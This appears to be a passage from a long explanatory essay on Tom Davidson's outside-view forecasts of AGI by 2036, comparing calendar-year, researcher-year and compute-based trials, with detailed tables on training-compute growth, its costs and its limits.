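| Typical years of failure by 2020 | Typical years from 2020 to 2036 | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 16 | 4.2% |
| 64 | 40 | 9.8% |
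| 159 | 16 | 3.4% |
| 159 | 40 | 8.0% |

In 1956, the researcher-year calculation would have given AGI a 35% chance of arriving by 2020, compared with 18% for the calendar-year calculation. The absence of AGI therefore counts more heavily against the researcher-year calculation.

Fast growth therefore raises the chance of AGI by a smaller factor with each failure. In 1956, the chance of AGI in the next year is 2.5 times as high with researcher-years as with calendar years. By 2021 it is twice as high, and after a thousand years of failure it would be only 1.2 times as high, even if research kept growing at 11%.

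The gap between the researcher-year and calendar-year forecasts closes sooner if growth slows. For his forecasts beyond 2036, Davidson assumes that the number of researchers grows at about 4% a year, close to the typical rate. This gives a chance of AGI by 2100 of about 21% with researcher-years and 18% with calendar years. The choice between these two units matters much more for a forecast to 2036 than for one to 2100.

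### Sensitivity to the inputs

Davidson repeats the calculation for a range of first-trial probabilities and growth rates, keeping the reference rate at 4.3%. His results for AGI by 2036, with a column for each first-trial probability per calendar year, are:

| Growth in researcher-years | Starting at 1/1000 | Starting at 1/300 | Starting at 1/100 | Starting at 1/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 1.1% | 3.2% | 7.3% | 11% |
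| 7% a year | 2.3% | 6.0% | 11% | 14% |
| 11% a year | 3.3% | 7.9% | 13% | 16% |
| 16% a year | 4.4% | 9.7% | 15% | 17% |
| 21% a year | 5.3% | 11% | 16% | 17% |
| Calendar years, for comparison | 1.5% | 4.2% | 8.9% | 12% |

The first-trial probability matters more than the growth rate. Moving from 1/1000 to 1/100, the range Davidson favours, multiplies the forecast by four at 11% growth. Moving from 7% growth to 16% multiplies the central forecast by only 1.6. His range for researcher-years runs from 2%, with 1/1000 and 7% growth, to 15%, with 1/100 and 16% growth. (Readers who use Epoch AI's explainer should note that it gives his first-trial probability as 4%. That is his calendar-year forecast for 2036, and using it as the first-trial probability would raise the researcher-year forecast to 18%.)

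Growth also matters more to sceptics than to optimists. Raising growth from 3% to 21% increases the forecast almost fivefold for someone who starts at 1/1000, but only from 11% to 17% for someone who starts at 1/50. The sceptic learns little from past failures, so extra steps raise the forecast almost in proportion. The optimist expected AGI long ago, and the extra failures cancel most of the effect of the extra steps.

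Each growth rate in the table applies to the whole period from 1956 to 2036, and the extreme rates can't describe the field's history. Starting from the ten people planned for the Dartmouth workshop, growth of 3% would give 64 researchers by 2019, and growth of 21% would give 1.6 million. Davidson suggests that someone who expects growth to speed up can use the row for the future rate. This works well, since growth of 11% until 2020 and 21% afterwards gives a probability of AGI of about 11%, the same as in the table's 21% row.

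The shortcut fails when growth slows. If growth fell from 11% to 3% in 2020, the forecast would be 5.6% instead of the 3.2% in the table, because the large existing workforce would keep adding to the total. Even with no growth after 2020, the forecast would be 4.7%, slightly above the calendar-year figure.

The number of virtual successes and the start date make more difference here than they do with calendar years, because there are more failures to count. With 0.5 virtual successes instead of 1, Davidson's central forecast falls from 7.9% to 5.8%, and the top of his range falls from 15% to 8.8%. Starting the count in 2000 removes most of the failures, which raises the central forecast to 10% and the top of the range to 25%. He takes both possibilities about equally seriously, treats them as cancelling out, and keeps his central forecast at 8%.

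### A more recent growth rate

Davidson's growth data end in 2019. The AI Index has since counted AI publications growing by an average of 8.8% a year between 2013 and 2024. At that rate, AI research gets through 2.0 typical years in each calendar year, and the forecast for 2036 is

32/(299+128+32) = 32/459, or 7.0%.

If we also rule out AGI through the end of 2025, five of the forecast years become past years without AGI. The forecast becomes 22/(299+138+22), or 4.8%, compared with 2.9% for calendar years. Those five years lower the forecast by about twice as much as the change in the growth rate does.

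These figures are calculated with Davidson's formula and are not published forecasts. The calculation applies a recent growth rate to the whole period since 1956 and assumes that the number of researchers grows as fast as the number of papers.

### Does the adjustment count growth twice?

The increase from 4.2% to 8% depends on the ratio of AI's growth to the reference rate, and the reference rate is a judgement. Davidson says it should ideally be the average growth rate of the research efforts behind his calendar-year estimate. He uses the national average instead, without measuring how fast those efforts grew.

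This matters because the time a past project took already reflects any growth in its staff. Suppose the projects behind the 1/300 estimate grew by 11% a year. Then 1/300 is already the right starting figure for a field growing as fast as AI, and raising the forecast because AI grows quickly counts the same growth twice. The researcher-year forecast should then be 4.2%. Intermediate reference rates give intermediate results:

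| Assumed growth of past projects | Chance of AGI by 2036, with AI growing at 11% |
|---|---|
| 2% | 12% |
| 4.3% | 8.0% |
| 6% | 6.5% |
| 8.6% | 5.1% |
| 11% | 4.2% |
| 15% | 3.3% |

The past projects may have grown faster than 4.3% a year. New fields often start with very few people, whereas national research in 1930 was already a large enterprise. A field that started with ten researchers in 1956 and grew by 4.3% a year would have had about 140 by 2019, which most people would consider small for a serious scientific field after six decades. Successful projects also tend to attract people, and Davidson's eleven examples were all successes. However, a project carried out by an established profession could have grown slowly throughout, in which case 4.3% might be too high.

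Davidson anticipates the objection. He advises people to give the calendar-year forecast more weight if they expected fast growth when they chose its first-trial probability, or if they based it on projects that grew unusually fast. He says he tried to avoid both, so the problem doesn't much affect his own weights. He also gives the result for a reference rate of 8.6%, the high end for individual fields.

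Trying to avoid the problem isn't enough, because the historical record includes the growth even if the forecaster ignores it. Davidson could reply that 1/300 is a rough judgement from several kinds of evidence, not an average of his eleven examples. The growth rate paired with it would then be equally uncertain, and he would have no strong reason to prefer 4.3% to 8.6%. The higher rate is arguably the fairer comparison, since AI is a single field and the 4.3% describes a whole country's research.

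Double counting can remove the entire increase over the calendar-year forecast, but it can't justify a forecast below 4.2% unless past projects grew faster than AI. Staff numbers for the eleven projects would largely settle the question, and Davidson lists the research effort behind past technologies as one of the topics he would like someone to study. Without those numbers, the case for a higher forecast is fragile. With the 8.6% reference rate and the more recent 8.8% growth in AI publications, the chance of AGI by 2036, given none by 2020, is 4.3%, almost the same as Davidson's calendar-year forecast.

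## How the growth of compute is measured

No one recorded how many people worked on AI in 1975, but a forecaster can often work out how much computation a program from 1975 needed, because its design determines the number of additions and multiplications. The data on compute therefore go back further and are more exact than the data on researcher-years. However, they mostly cover single training runs, which account for only a small part of the compute that AI companies now use for research. The data have also become less exact as the leading companies disclose less about their models.

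### Estimating one training run

Training a neural network on an example takes two steps. A forward pass produces an output, and a backward pass calculates how to adjust the network to improve later outputs. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so the two together take about three times as much as the forward pass alone. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an influential 2018 analysis also known as *AI and Compute*, used this factor of three to estimate training compute from a network's design.

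For language models, the calculation reduces to a short formula. A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, and a token is a word or part of a word. In a dense model, every parameter takes part in processing every token, with one multiplication and one addition. That makes 2 FLOP per parameter for the forward pass and 6 with the backward pass:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

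OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11), or 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI lists 3.1 × 10^23 in its table of notable models.

Many recent models, unlike dense ones, send each token through only part of the network, so only the parameters in that part belong in the formula. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion for each token, so using the larger number would overstate its training compute almost elevenfold.

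If a developer doesn't publish the number of parameters or tokens, one can start from the hardware instead:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × running time × utilisation.

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that chips achieve in practice. The creators of AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, reported training it for five to six days on two chips, each with a peak speed of 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP per second. OpenAI assumed a utilisation of one third and estimated that the training took 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP. Counting the operations directly gave 4.7 × 10^17. OpenAI aimed for its estimates to be accurate within a factor of two to three for systems after 2012, but only within an order of magnitude for older ones.

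For the leading models of recent years, most of the inputs to a compute estimate are guesses. Drawing partly on satellite images of a data centre in Arizona, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second. At a utilisation of one third, the two low figures give 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP and the two high ones give 4.7 × 10^26. Epoch AI's table lists 2.1 × 10^26, near the middle of that range. For Sora Turbo, OpenAI's video generator, the range is 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP.

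Utilisation has become harder to estimate because developers now rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. The model generates a lot of text during this training, which uses chips inefficiently. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume a utilisation of 15% to 35% for ordinary training. For reinforcement learning, they assume 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. It is also unclear where a training run begins. If a developer uses a large model to write training data for a small one, the large model's compute could reasonably count towards the small one's total.

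As with counts of researchers, an error that affects every model equally doesn't change the growth rate. An error in a single estimate changes it modestly. If compute grows fivefold a year for five years and the last estimate is three times too high, measured growth is 6.2-fold a year instead of fivefold. But if a forecaster counts each 1% rise in compute as a trial, that single error adds 110 trials, about as many as AI research gets from ten years of growth in researcher-years.

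### From Moore's law to fivefold growth

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected training compute figures for 123 milestone systems. Between 1952 and 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months (48% growth a year), which is close to Moore's law. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years over the same period, almost all the growth came from better hardware, and spending on a milestone system rose by less than 5% a year. The estimated doubling time depends on only 19 systems in 58 years, but OpenAI found a similar trend and noticed that the field's booms and busts hardly affected it.

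Growth became much faster around 2010, although researchers disagreed about how fast. OpenAI found that compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about tenfold a year. It estimated that AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go-playing program, used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet.

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, argued that this rate of growth would soon make experiments unaffordable. OpenAI estimated that the hardware for the largest runs cost several million dollars. If that cost started at $5 million, compute grew tenfold a year and performance per dollar improved by 40% a year, then in a little over six years it would pass $1 trillion, which was OpenAI's figure for the world's annual spending on hardware.

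The 300,000-fold increase also depends on a single uncertain estimate of AlphaGo Zero's compute. Epoch AI's current table puts it at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, only 1,400 times AlexNet's total. Epoch AI noted in 2024 that most of AlphaGo Zero's compute went into simulating games to generate training data, so the two estimates may differ because only one includes those games. With the lower estimate, compute grew 4.2-fold a year from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. But the same table lists GNMT, a Google translation system from 2016, at ten times AlphaGo Zero's compute, and growth from AlexNet to GNMT was elevenfold a year.

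The high estimate for AlphaGo Zero also led to the opposite conclusion. As Sevilla and colleagues report, Alex Lyzhov argued in 2021 that growth had stalled, because GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had three years earlier. With the lower figure, GPT-3 used nearly 500 times as much. A growth rate calculated from a pair of record-holders is therefore unreliable, and later studies fit a trend to many models. Their results still depend on which models they include:

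| Systems | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone systems | 1952–2010 | 1.5× |
| Milestone systems, without the very largest | 2010–2022 | 4.3× |
| Very large systems | 2015–2022 | 2.3× |
| Ten largest systems at any time | 2010–2024 | 5.3× |
| Ten largest systems, without AlphaGo Zero and a sister program | 2018–2024 | 4.2× |
| Notable language models | 2017–2024 | 9.5× |
| Ten largest language models at any time | 2020–2024 | 5.0× |

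The first three rows come from Sevilla and colleagues, the rest from Epoch AI's 2024 analysis. The figure of 2.3 is the least reliable. It covers only 16 systems. Sevilla and colleagues first picked these out by judgement, and they say they are not confident that the systems form a separate group. The figure of 9.5 is high because language models started small and caught up with the largest systems around 2020.

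Epoch AI now estimates that training compute for the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval from fourfold to sixfold. Its 2024 analysis checked a similar rate against later models. Starting from GPT-3 in May 2020, fourfold annual growth would put the largest training run at 1 × 10^25 FLOP by the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, and fivefold growth would put it at 3 × 10^25. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2 × 10^25. This isn't an independent test, because the data behind the rate include GPT-4. Using only data from before GPT-3 would have given annual growth of 3.2-fold for all notable models and 6.9-fold for the largest, and predictions for GPT-4 based on those two rates differ almost ninefold.

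Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges that data on closed models are limited after early 2025, so fivefold annual growth since then is partly an extrapolation. As of July 2026, Epoch AI listed xAI's Grok 4, released a year earlier, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Training compute grew 4.2-fold a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4. If the largest run had kept growing fivefold a year, it would have reached 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by July 2026. Either developers have trained much larger models without disclosing enough to estimate their size, or growth has slowed.

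### More chips, longer runs and better chips

For the ten largest models at any time since 2018, Epoch AI divides the growth into three parts:

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|
| More chips in each run | 1.69× | 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53× | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 27% |

The shares are on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying the three rates gives 3.6, less than the 4.2 Epoch AI finds directly, because many models lack one or more of the figures. Utilisation may also have improved by about 10% a year, but only 22 models have data on it.

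Growth in training compute can also be split into growth in spending and growth in performance per dollar. Epoch AI finds that training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, and that AI chips' performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives 5.2-fold annual growth, close to the measured fivefold growth. The 49% figure covers a short and uneven period, in which performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's earlier estimate of the long-run trend was 35% a year.

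On these figures, higher spending accounts for about three-quarters of the growth, whereas before 2010 it accounted for almost none. Forecasters could expect the older trend to continue as long as engineers kept improving chips, but the current trend also requires spending to grow 3.5-fold every year.

Training runs will stop getting longer once they reach their economic limit, perhaps around 2027. Without the recent 1.4-fold annual increase in their length, training compute would grow 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. Epoch AI notes that developers could compensate by adding chips faster or by spreading one run across several data centres.

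### Which compute to count

The largest training run is only one of the quantities that people call compute, and it has grown faster than the others:

| Quantity | Period | Growth per year | 1% rises per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest language-model training runs | Since 2020 | 5× | 162 |
| OpenAI's total capacity | 2024–2025 | 4.1× | 142 |
| Largest single data centre | Since August 2024 | 3.3× | 119 |
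| OpenAI's research compute | 2025 | About 2.7× | 100 |
| New AI chips sold worldwide each quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5× | 92 |

OpenAI's capacity is unusually well documented because the company has published the electrical power of the data centres it uses. This was about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures into the number of H100s with the same peak speed, which rose about 17-fold in two years, from 103,000 to 1.74 million. This number grew faster than power, which roughly tripled each year, because newer chips do more computation per watt. For the largest data centre, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports a doubling every seven months.

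Much of this capacity serves users, and developers use the rest, called research compute, for experiments and training. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute and $1.8 billion on running its products, so research made up about 74% of the total. By 2025 that share had fallen to about half. If total capacity quadrupled over the same period, research compute grew 2.7-fold.

Growth in research compute can also be estimated from spending. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Multiplying that 1.8-fold rise by 1.49, for the 49% improvement in performance per dollar, again gives 2.7. The agreement is partly luck, because the $5 billion figure assumes that OpenAI spreads certain costs over two years in its accounts. If it spreads them over four,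 spending in 2024 was $7 billion and research compute grew only 1.9-fold. On the other hand, Epoch AI's median estimates imply that total capacity grew 4.5-fold in 2025, which raises the result of the first calculation to 3.1. OpenAI's research compute probably grew two- to threefold in 2025, well below the rate for the largest training runs.

AI companies use most of their research compute for experiments at various scales, data generation and models they never release, rather than for the final training runs of released models. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers, according to stock-market filings covering periods in 2024 and 2025. Final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending, because experiments tend to use chips less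 efficiently. If OpenAI's other research used chips half as efficiently as its final runs did, the final runs performed 17.5% of the operations.

A forecaster who counts effort should therefore use research compute, summed across all developers. Failed experiments are part of the effort to build AGI, just as a count of researcher-years includes the years spent on abandoned ideas. OpenAI argued in 2018 for counting the compute used to train a single model, because that number was most likely to track how powerful the best models are. This is a good reason if the forecaster expects AGI to arrive once a single training run is large enough, but a weaker one if the aim is to measure how much research has taken place.

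GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, shows how the two measures can diverge. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI very likely used less compute to train it than to train GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Until recently, developers spent about a hundred times as much on pre-training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, as on the later stages, called post-training. New reinforcement-learning methods made post-training far more productive. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that would have needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could reach the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same amount of post-training. OpenAI scaled up post-training on a smaller model, partly because repeating the experiments on a model the size of GPT-4.5 would have taken too much time and compute.

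If compute growth is measured by the largest training run, GPT-5 adds no trials because it used less training compute than GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI's spending on research compute nearly doubled that year. Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary and thought GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

The largest training run is also weak evidence of which developer does the most research. At the end of 2025, xAI probably had the least compute of the five leading American developers, with the equivalent of about 615,000 H100s, yet it had trained the largest known model, Grok 4. OpenAI could have repeated that run in about ten days by using all the capacity it had at the time, at a utilisation of one third.

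Usable figures for research compute cover only a few companies and a year or two. Data on the largest training run go back to 1952, so forecasters must use them for most of the period. The largest run is a reasonable substitute for research compute as long as final runs take a steady share of it. But if the largest run grows fivefold a year while research compute grows 2.7-fold, a final run that takes 10% of a company's research compute would take all of it within four years. Over a period as long as Davidson's sixteen years, the two have to grow at similar rates.

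All these figures rely on peak speeds, and Epoch AI warns that a chip's real performance can differ from its specifications. How much useful work the same chips can do also depends on the task. Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the world's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Running agents depends on memory and communication between chips as well, which a count of FLOP doesn't measure.

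### What limits further growth

A training run can use only the compute its developer has, and the number of chips produced worldwide limits how much all developers have. Since 2024 the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

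Leading developers have grown faster than this by taking a larger share of the supply. OpenAI used perhaps 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five leading American developers together probably used less than half. Epoch AI considers a case in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% between them and quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples. The two companies would hold about 80% of that stock within five years. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as the world's.

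AI companies also have to divide their chips between research and serving customers. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the number of tokens the world can generate for users is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand appears to be growing about tenfold. Companies that need revenue to pay for chips may keep moving compute from research to their products, as OpenAI did between 2024 and 2025.

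Electrical power limits growth too. If OpenAI's power use kept tripling each year, it would reach about 460 gigawatts by the end of 2030, enough for about 365 million American homes, more than twice as many as exist. OpenAI forecasts low double-digit gigawatts of capacity in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts at the end of the year, growth will have slowed to 2.5-fold a year.

A lack of money is unlikely to stop the growth of compute immediately. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), the largest cloud companies expected to spend nearly $700 billion on AI in 2026 and still could not buy enough compute to meet demand. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annual revenue was less than $9 billion. Lenders accepted the risk largely because two suppliers, Broadcom and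 Google, agreed to cover part of the losses if payments stopped. For Anthropic's chips, lenders charged 5.75% interest on most of the debt that Broadcom supported and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that it did not. Part of that gap exists because the lenders with Broadcom's support are also repaid first.

Epoch AI concludes that the growth in leading developers' compute can't continue for long unless AI greatly accelerates economic growth, because of the investment required. It suggests that worldwide investment in AI chips and data centres might be about $1 trillion in 2027. Once the leading developers use most of the supply, fourfold annual growth in their compute would require investment to rise about 2.7-fold a year, even with performance per dollar improving by 49% a year. Investment would then exceed $7 trillion in 2029, or around 7% of the present world economy.

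Its *Trends in AI* dashboard is more optimistic and describes the current trends in training compute and cost as apparently set to continue through 2030. Extending the largest run from Grok 4, which cost about $500 million to train, shows what that would involve:

| Growth in the largest run per year | Size at the end of 2030 | Cost at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 5× (trend since 2020) | 3.5 × 10^30 FLOP | $390 billion |
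| 3.6× (the same trend without longer runs) | 5.7 × 10^29 FLOP | $64 billion |
| 2.5× (growth in chip sales) | 7.7 × 10^28 FLOP | $8.6 billion |

The costs are based on the assumption that performance per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute for all purposes in 2026, so a $390 billion training run seems implausible without the economic acceleration that Epoch AI describes.

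Current building plans fit the middle row better. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, more than twice as many as the largest data centre has now. A training run that used the whole site for 8.6 months, at a utilisation of one third, would finish in the autumn of 2028 with about 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP. That is 54 times the training compute of Grok 4, or growth of about 3.5-fold a year. Faster growth would require a larger site, a run spread across several sites, or more computation from the same chips.

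## The case for compute, and the probability it gives

A forecaster who counts computation gets a higher probability of AGI than one who counts years or researchers, because compute has grown fastest. Davidson's central estimate using compute is 15% by 2036, compared with 8% for researcher-years and 4% for calendar years. The 15% estimate depends on the assumption that computation brings AGI closer. It also requires a chance of success for each increase in computation, which is hard to estimate from history because most past technologies involved no computation.

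### Why computation might set the pace

The idea long predates today's AI systems. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil each estimated how many operations per second the brain performs, then extended the trend in the price of computing to find when affordable machines would match it. They treated that date as a guide to when machines would be as intelligent as people. On this view, AI researchers in the 1970s failed mainly because their computers were far too weak, so their failures are weak evidence of how hard the problem is. Kurzweil expected the software to follow some years after the hardware.

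Davidson cites two more recent works. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton observed that in fields such as chess, Go and speech recognition, programs built on researchers' own knowledge of the subject eventually lost to programs that relied on search or learning and used far more computation. The following year, OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* found that a language model's error in predicting text falls as a power of its training compute. This fits counting effort in percentage increases in compute, because each 1% increase lowers the error by the same proportion in a small model and a large one. But nobody knows how low the error would have to be for AGI, so we can't infer from the law that each reduction is equally likely to produce it.

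Events since then have mostly supported the emphasis on compute. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Ajeya Cotra's compute-based forecast, credits most of AI's improvement since 2020 to the building of giant data centres. It adds that better techniques have multiplied the effect of compute, as Cotra assumed.

Davidson writes the idea as a variant of the Jones equation:

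dA/dt = δ (dC/dt) A^φ

C is the largest amount of compute anyone has used to develop a single AI system, and it replaces cumulative researcher-years. The level of technology, A, is then a power of C. If equal percentage rises in A have equal chances of producing AGI, so do equal percentage rises in C.

He would have preferred to count all the compute ever used in AI research, but that total is harder to measure and forecast. An earlier draft defined a trial as a 1% fall in the price of compute, but that left out the growth in spending. Counting only the record oddly ignores models that don't break it, however much their developers learn from building them. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 was the first model to use more than 10^26 FLOP, in February 2025, and that about 30 models will have done so by the start of 2027 if trends continue. Only those that set a new record will add to the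 count.

Compute is also easier to measure than research work, although the estimates for recent models are rough. Epoch AI puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, and labels its figure for Claude Opus 4 speculative. But that ninefold range is only about three doublings, compared with about 70 doublings in the record for training compute since 1956.

### Hardware without a method

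The main objection is that computers can't produce AGI until someone knows what to run on them. On Davidson's figures, $1 billion could have bought hardware as fast as the brain in about 2000. Nobody spent that much on a single AI system, presumably because nobody had a program that would have justified it. As late as 2020, the largest training run cost about $4.6 million.

In 2021, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made a version of this objection to Cotra's forecast. As Astral Codex Ten describes it, he distrusted her attempts to derive AGI's compute needs from biology. He also expected a paradigm shift that a steady gain in algorithmic efficiency couldn't represent. People couldn't build an aeroplane in 1900 but could in 1920, and a trend in the supply of some input would have been a poor guide to when they would first manage it.

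Astral Codex Ten replies that no such change had happened by early 2026. It finds only two breaks in the trends. Training runs began growing faster around 2010, and around 2024 developers learned to improve a model's answers by letting it use more compute while answering. The second break seems too small to count as the shift Yudkowsky had in mind.

But the second break matters more for a count of training compute than this reply suggests. C excludes the compute that a model uses while answering, and also the experiments that taught developers how to train models to use that compute well. Someone watching only the record would have missed this progress, including GPT-5.

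Another reply is that compute helps researchers find methods, because with more of it they can test more ideas, including some that don't work on a small scale. The basic design of the image-recognition program AlexNet dates from the 1980s, but researchers needed faster chips and more data to show how good it was. This is another reason to count all research compute and not just the record-breaking run.

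Davidson's forecast also depends on a weaker claim than Moravec's or Kurzweil's, because he doesn't assume that enough hardware guarantees AGI. In the calculation below, the first doubling of compute after 1956 has about a 1% chance of producing AGI, which allows for a large chance that the method is missing. The objection still applies to how he spreads the probability over time. If AGI depends on an idea that nobody has had, the doublings before that idea have no chance of success, and the ones just after it may have a very good chance.

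Doubting the method doesn't necessarily mean expecting AGI later, either. Yudkowsky expected AGI sooner than Cotra did. He argued that if the current approach would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find a better one first. According to Astral Codex Ten, he was right that her forecast was too late, although the current approach improved quickly and the better one hasn't appeared.

### An exchange rate between research and compute

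Davidson sets the chance of AGI per step in two ways. The first converts his researcher-year forecast using an exchange rate, X. He assumes that one doubling of cumulative researcher-years is as likely to produce AGI as X doublings of the compute used in the largest training run.

To estimate X, he uses the 44-fold ImageNet gain that OpenAI measured over seven years, or about 5.5 halvings of the compute needed. Cumulative research about doubled in that time, so one doubling of research saved as much compute as 5.5 doublings would have supplied. He rounds X to 5. The person in isolation since 1956 isn't supposed to know any of this, so Davidson treats the ImageNet result as one extra message. (A footnote in Open Philanthropy's edition of his report defines X as the effect of compute divided by the effect of research. It should be the other way round, and the calculations use the correct version.)

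At the typical growth rate of 4.3%, the 299 imaginary years of failure equal 18.2 doublings of research, or 90.8 doublings of compute.

Davidson counts the real failures starting from the compute that one dollar could buy in 1956. By 2020, the price of compute had fallen by eleven orders of magnitude, so the compute a dollar could buy had doubled 36.5 times. Spending on the largest run had risen from $1 to the $4.6 million that GPT-3 cost, which adds 22.1 doublings, for a total of about 59.

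For the years to 2036, he expects the price to fall another hundredfold, or 6.6 doublings, and considers two levels of spending. In the cautious scenario the largest run costs $100 million, which brings the total to 11 doublings. In the aggressive scenario it costs $100 billion, and the total is 21. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then

11.1/(90.8+58.7+11.1) = 6.9%

in the cautious scenario and

21.1/(90.8+58.7+21.1) = 12%

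in the aggressive one. Davidson gives them almost equal weight, for an average of about 9.5%.

Starting from the first dollar is arbitrary, but the choice has little effect on the probability. Davidson reports that starting from $100 would add only about two percentage points. A footnote in Open Philanthropy's edition gives the fall in the price of compute as 13.5 orders of magnitude instead of eleven, and using that figure lowers the cautious result only from 6.9% to 6.6%.

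X matters far more. In this table, which gives Davidson's own results, the first number in each pair is for the cautious scenario and the second for the aggressive one:

| First-trial probability per calendar year | Calendar years | X = 1 | X = 5 | X = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 15%, 25% | 11%, 20% | 8.7%, 15% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 13%, 22% | 7.0%, 13% | 4.4%, 8.1% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 8.6%, 15% | 3.0%, 5.5% | 1.6%, 3.1% |
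| 1/3000 | 0.52% | 4.4%, 8.1% | 1.1%, 2.1% | 0.58%, 1.1% |

(Small differences from the figures above are due to rounding.) If X is 10 and spending stays low, counting compute gives almost the same forecast as counting years. If X is 1 and spending rises sharply, even an extremely sceptical starting probability of 1/3000 gives 8%. When failures are counted from 1956, no starting probability can raise the cautious figure above 16% or the aggressive one above 26%, because those are the shares of all doublings from 1956 to 2036 that would come after 2020 in each case.

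Davidson argues that even with an X as high as 5, compute can be the main driver of recent progress, because it has grown so quickly that it can contribute most even if each doubling is worth little. Compute that grows fivefold a year doubles 2.3 times in that year, which at X = 5 is worth 0.46 doublings of research. Research itself grows by 11% a year, or 0.15 doublings. Before 2010, training compute grew by 48% a year, which was worth only 0.11 doublings of research, less than the research itself.

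### The weakness of the ImageNet figure

Davidson thought his estimate of X might be too low, because researchers also contribute in ways the ImageNet comparison leaves out, such as inventing new architectures. Cotra used the same 44-fold gain in her forecast, then adjusted it to allow for slower progress. Astral Codex Ten identifies this as her largest error. Cotra, and Davidson in a later model, expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but the estimate for 2020 to 2025 was a threefold gain each year. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and matching a 2012 image-recognition program was an easy task.

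Putting the faster rate into the exchange-rate method oddly lowers its forecasts, whereas the same correction brings AGI closer in Cotra's model. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year while cumulative research grows by 11%, X rises to 10.5 and the forecasts fall to 4.3% and 7.8%.

The forecasts fall because Davidson holds the chance per doubling of research fixed and uses X only to convert it into a chance per doubling of compute. If research turns out to achieve more than he thought, the calculation lowers the chance per doubling of compute and leaves the chance per doubling of research unchanged. Letting faster progress raise both would avoid this, but then the chance would no longer come from the record of typical fields.

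The chance per doubling of research comes from typical fields, so the calculation strictly needs the number of doublings of AI compute that are equivalent to one doubling of research in a typical field. The ImageNet result compares AI compute with AI research instead, so it is a fair substitute only if AI research has typical returns.

Lower estimates of X are also defensible. The default returns in *GATE* correspond to an X of 1.25, which gives forecasts of 12% and 21%. Varying X across its plausible range, roughly 1 to 10, changes the result about threefold, more than switching between the two spending scenarios does.

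### Biological markers

Davidson's second method avoids X by estimating how much computation nature used to produce general intelligence. He concedes that it departs from the spirit of an outside view, and he doesn't literally believe the hypotheses behind it. He includes it because the results are similar to those of the first method.

His colleague Joe Carlsmith's median estimate is that matching the brain's performance takes 10^15 FLOP per second. Two weeks contain about 10^6 seconds and thirty years about 10^9. Together with Cotra's estimate for evolution, this gives three quantities:

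| Marker | Computation | How Davidson uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks of brain activity | 10^21 FLOP | No chance of AGI below this level |
| A human upbringing, to age 30 | 10^24 FLOP | Even chance of AGI by this level |
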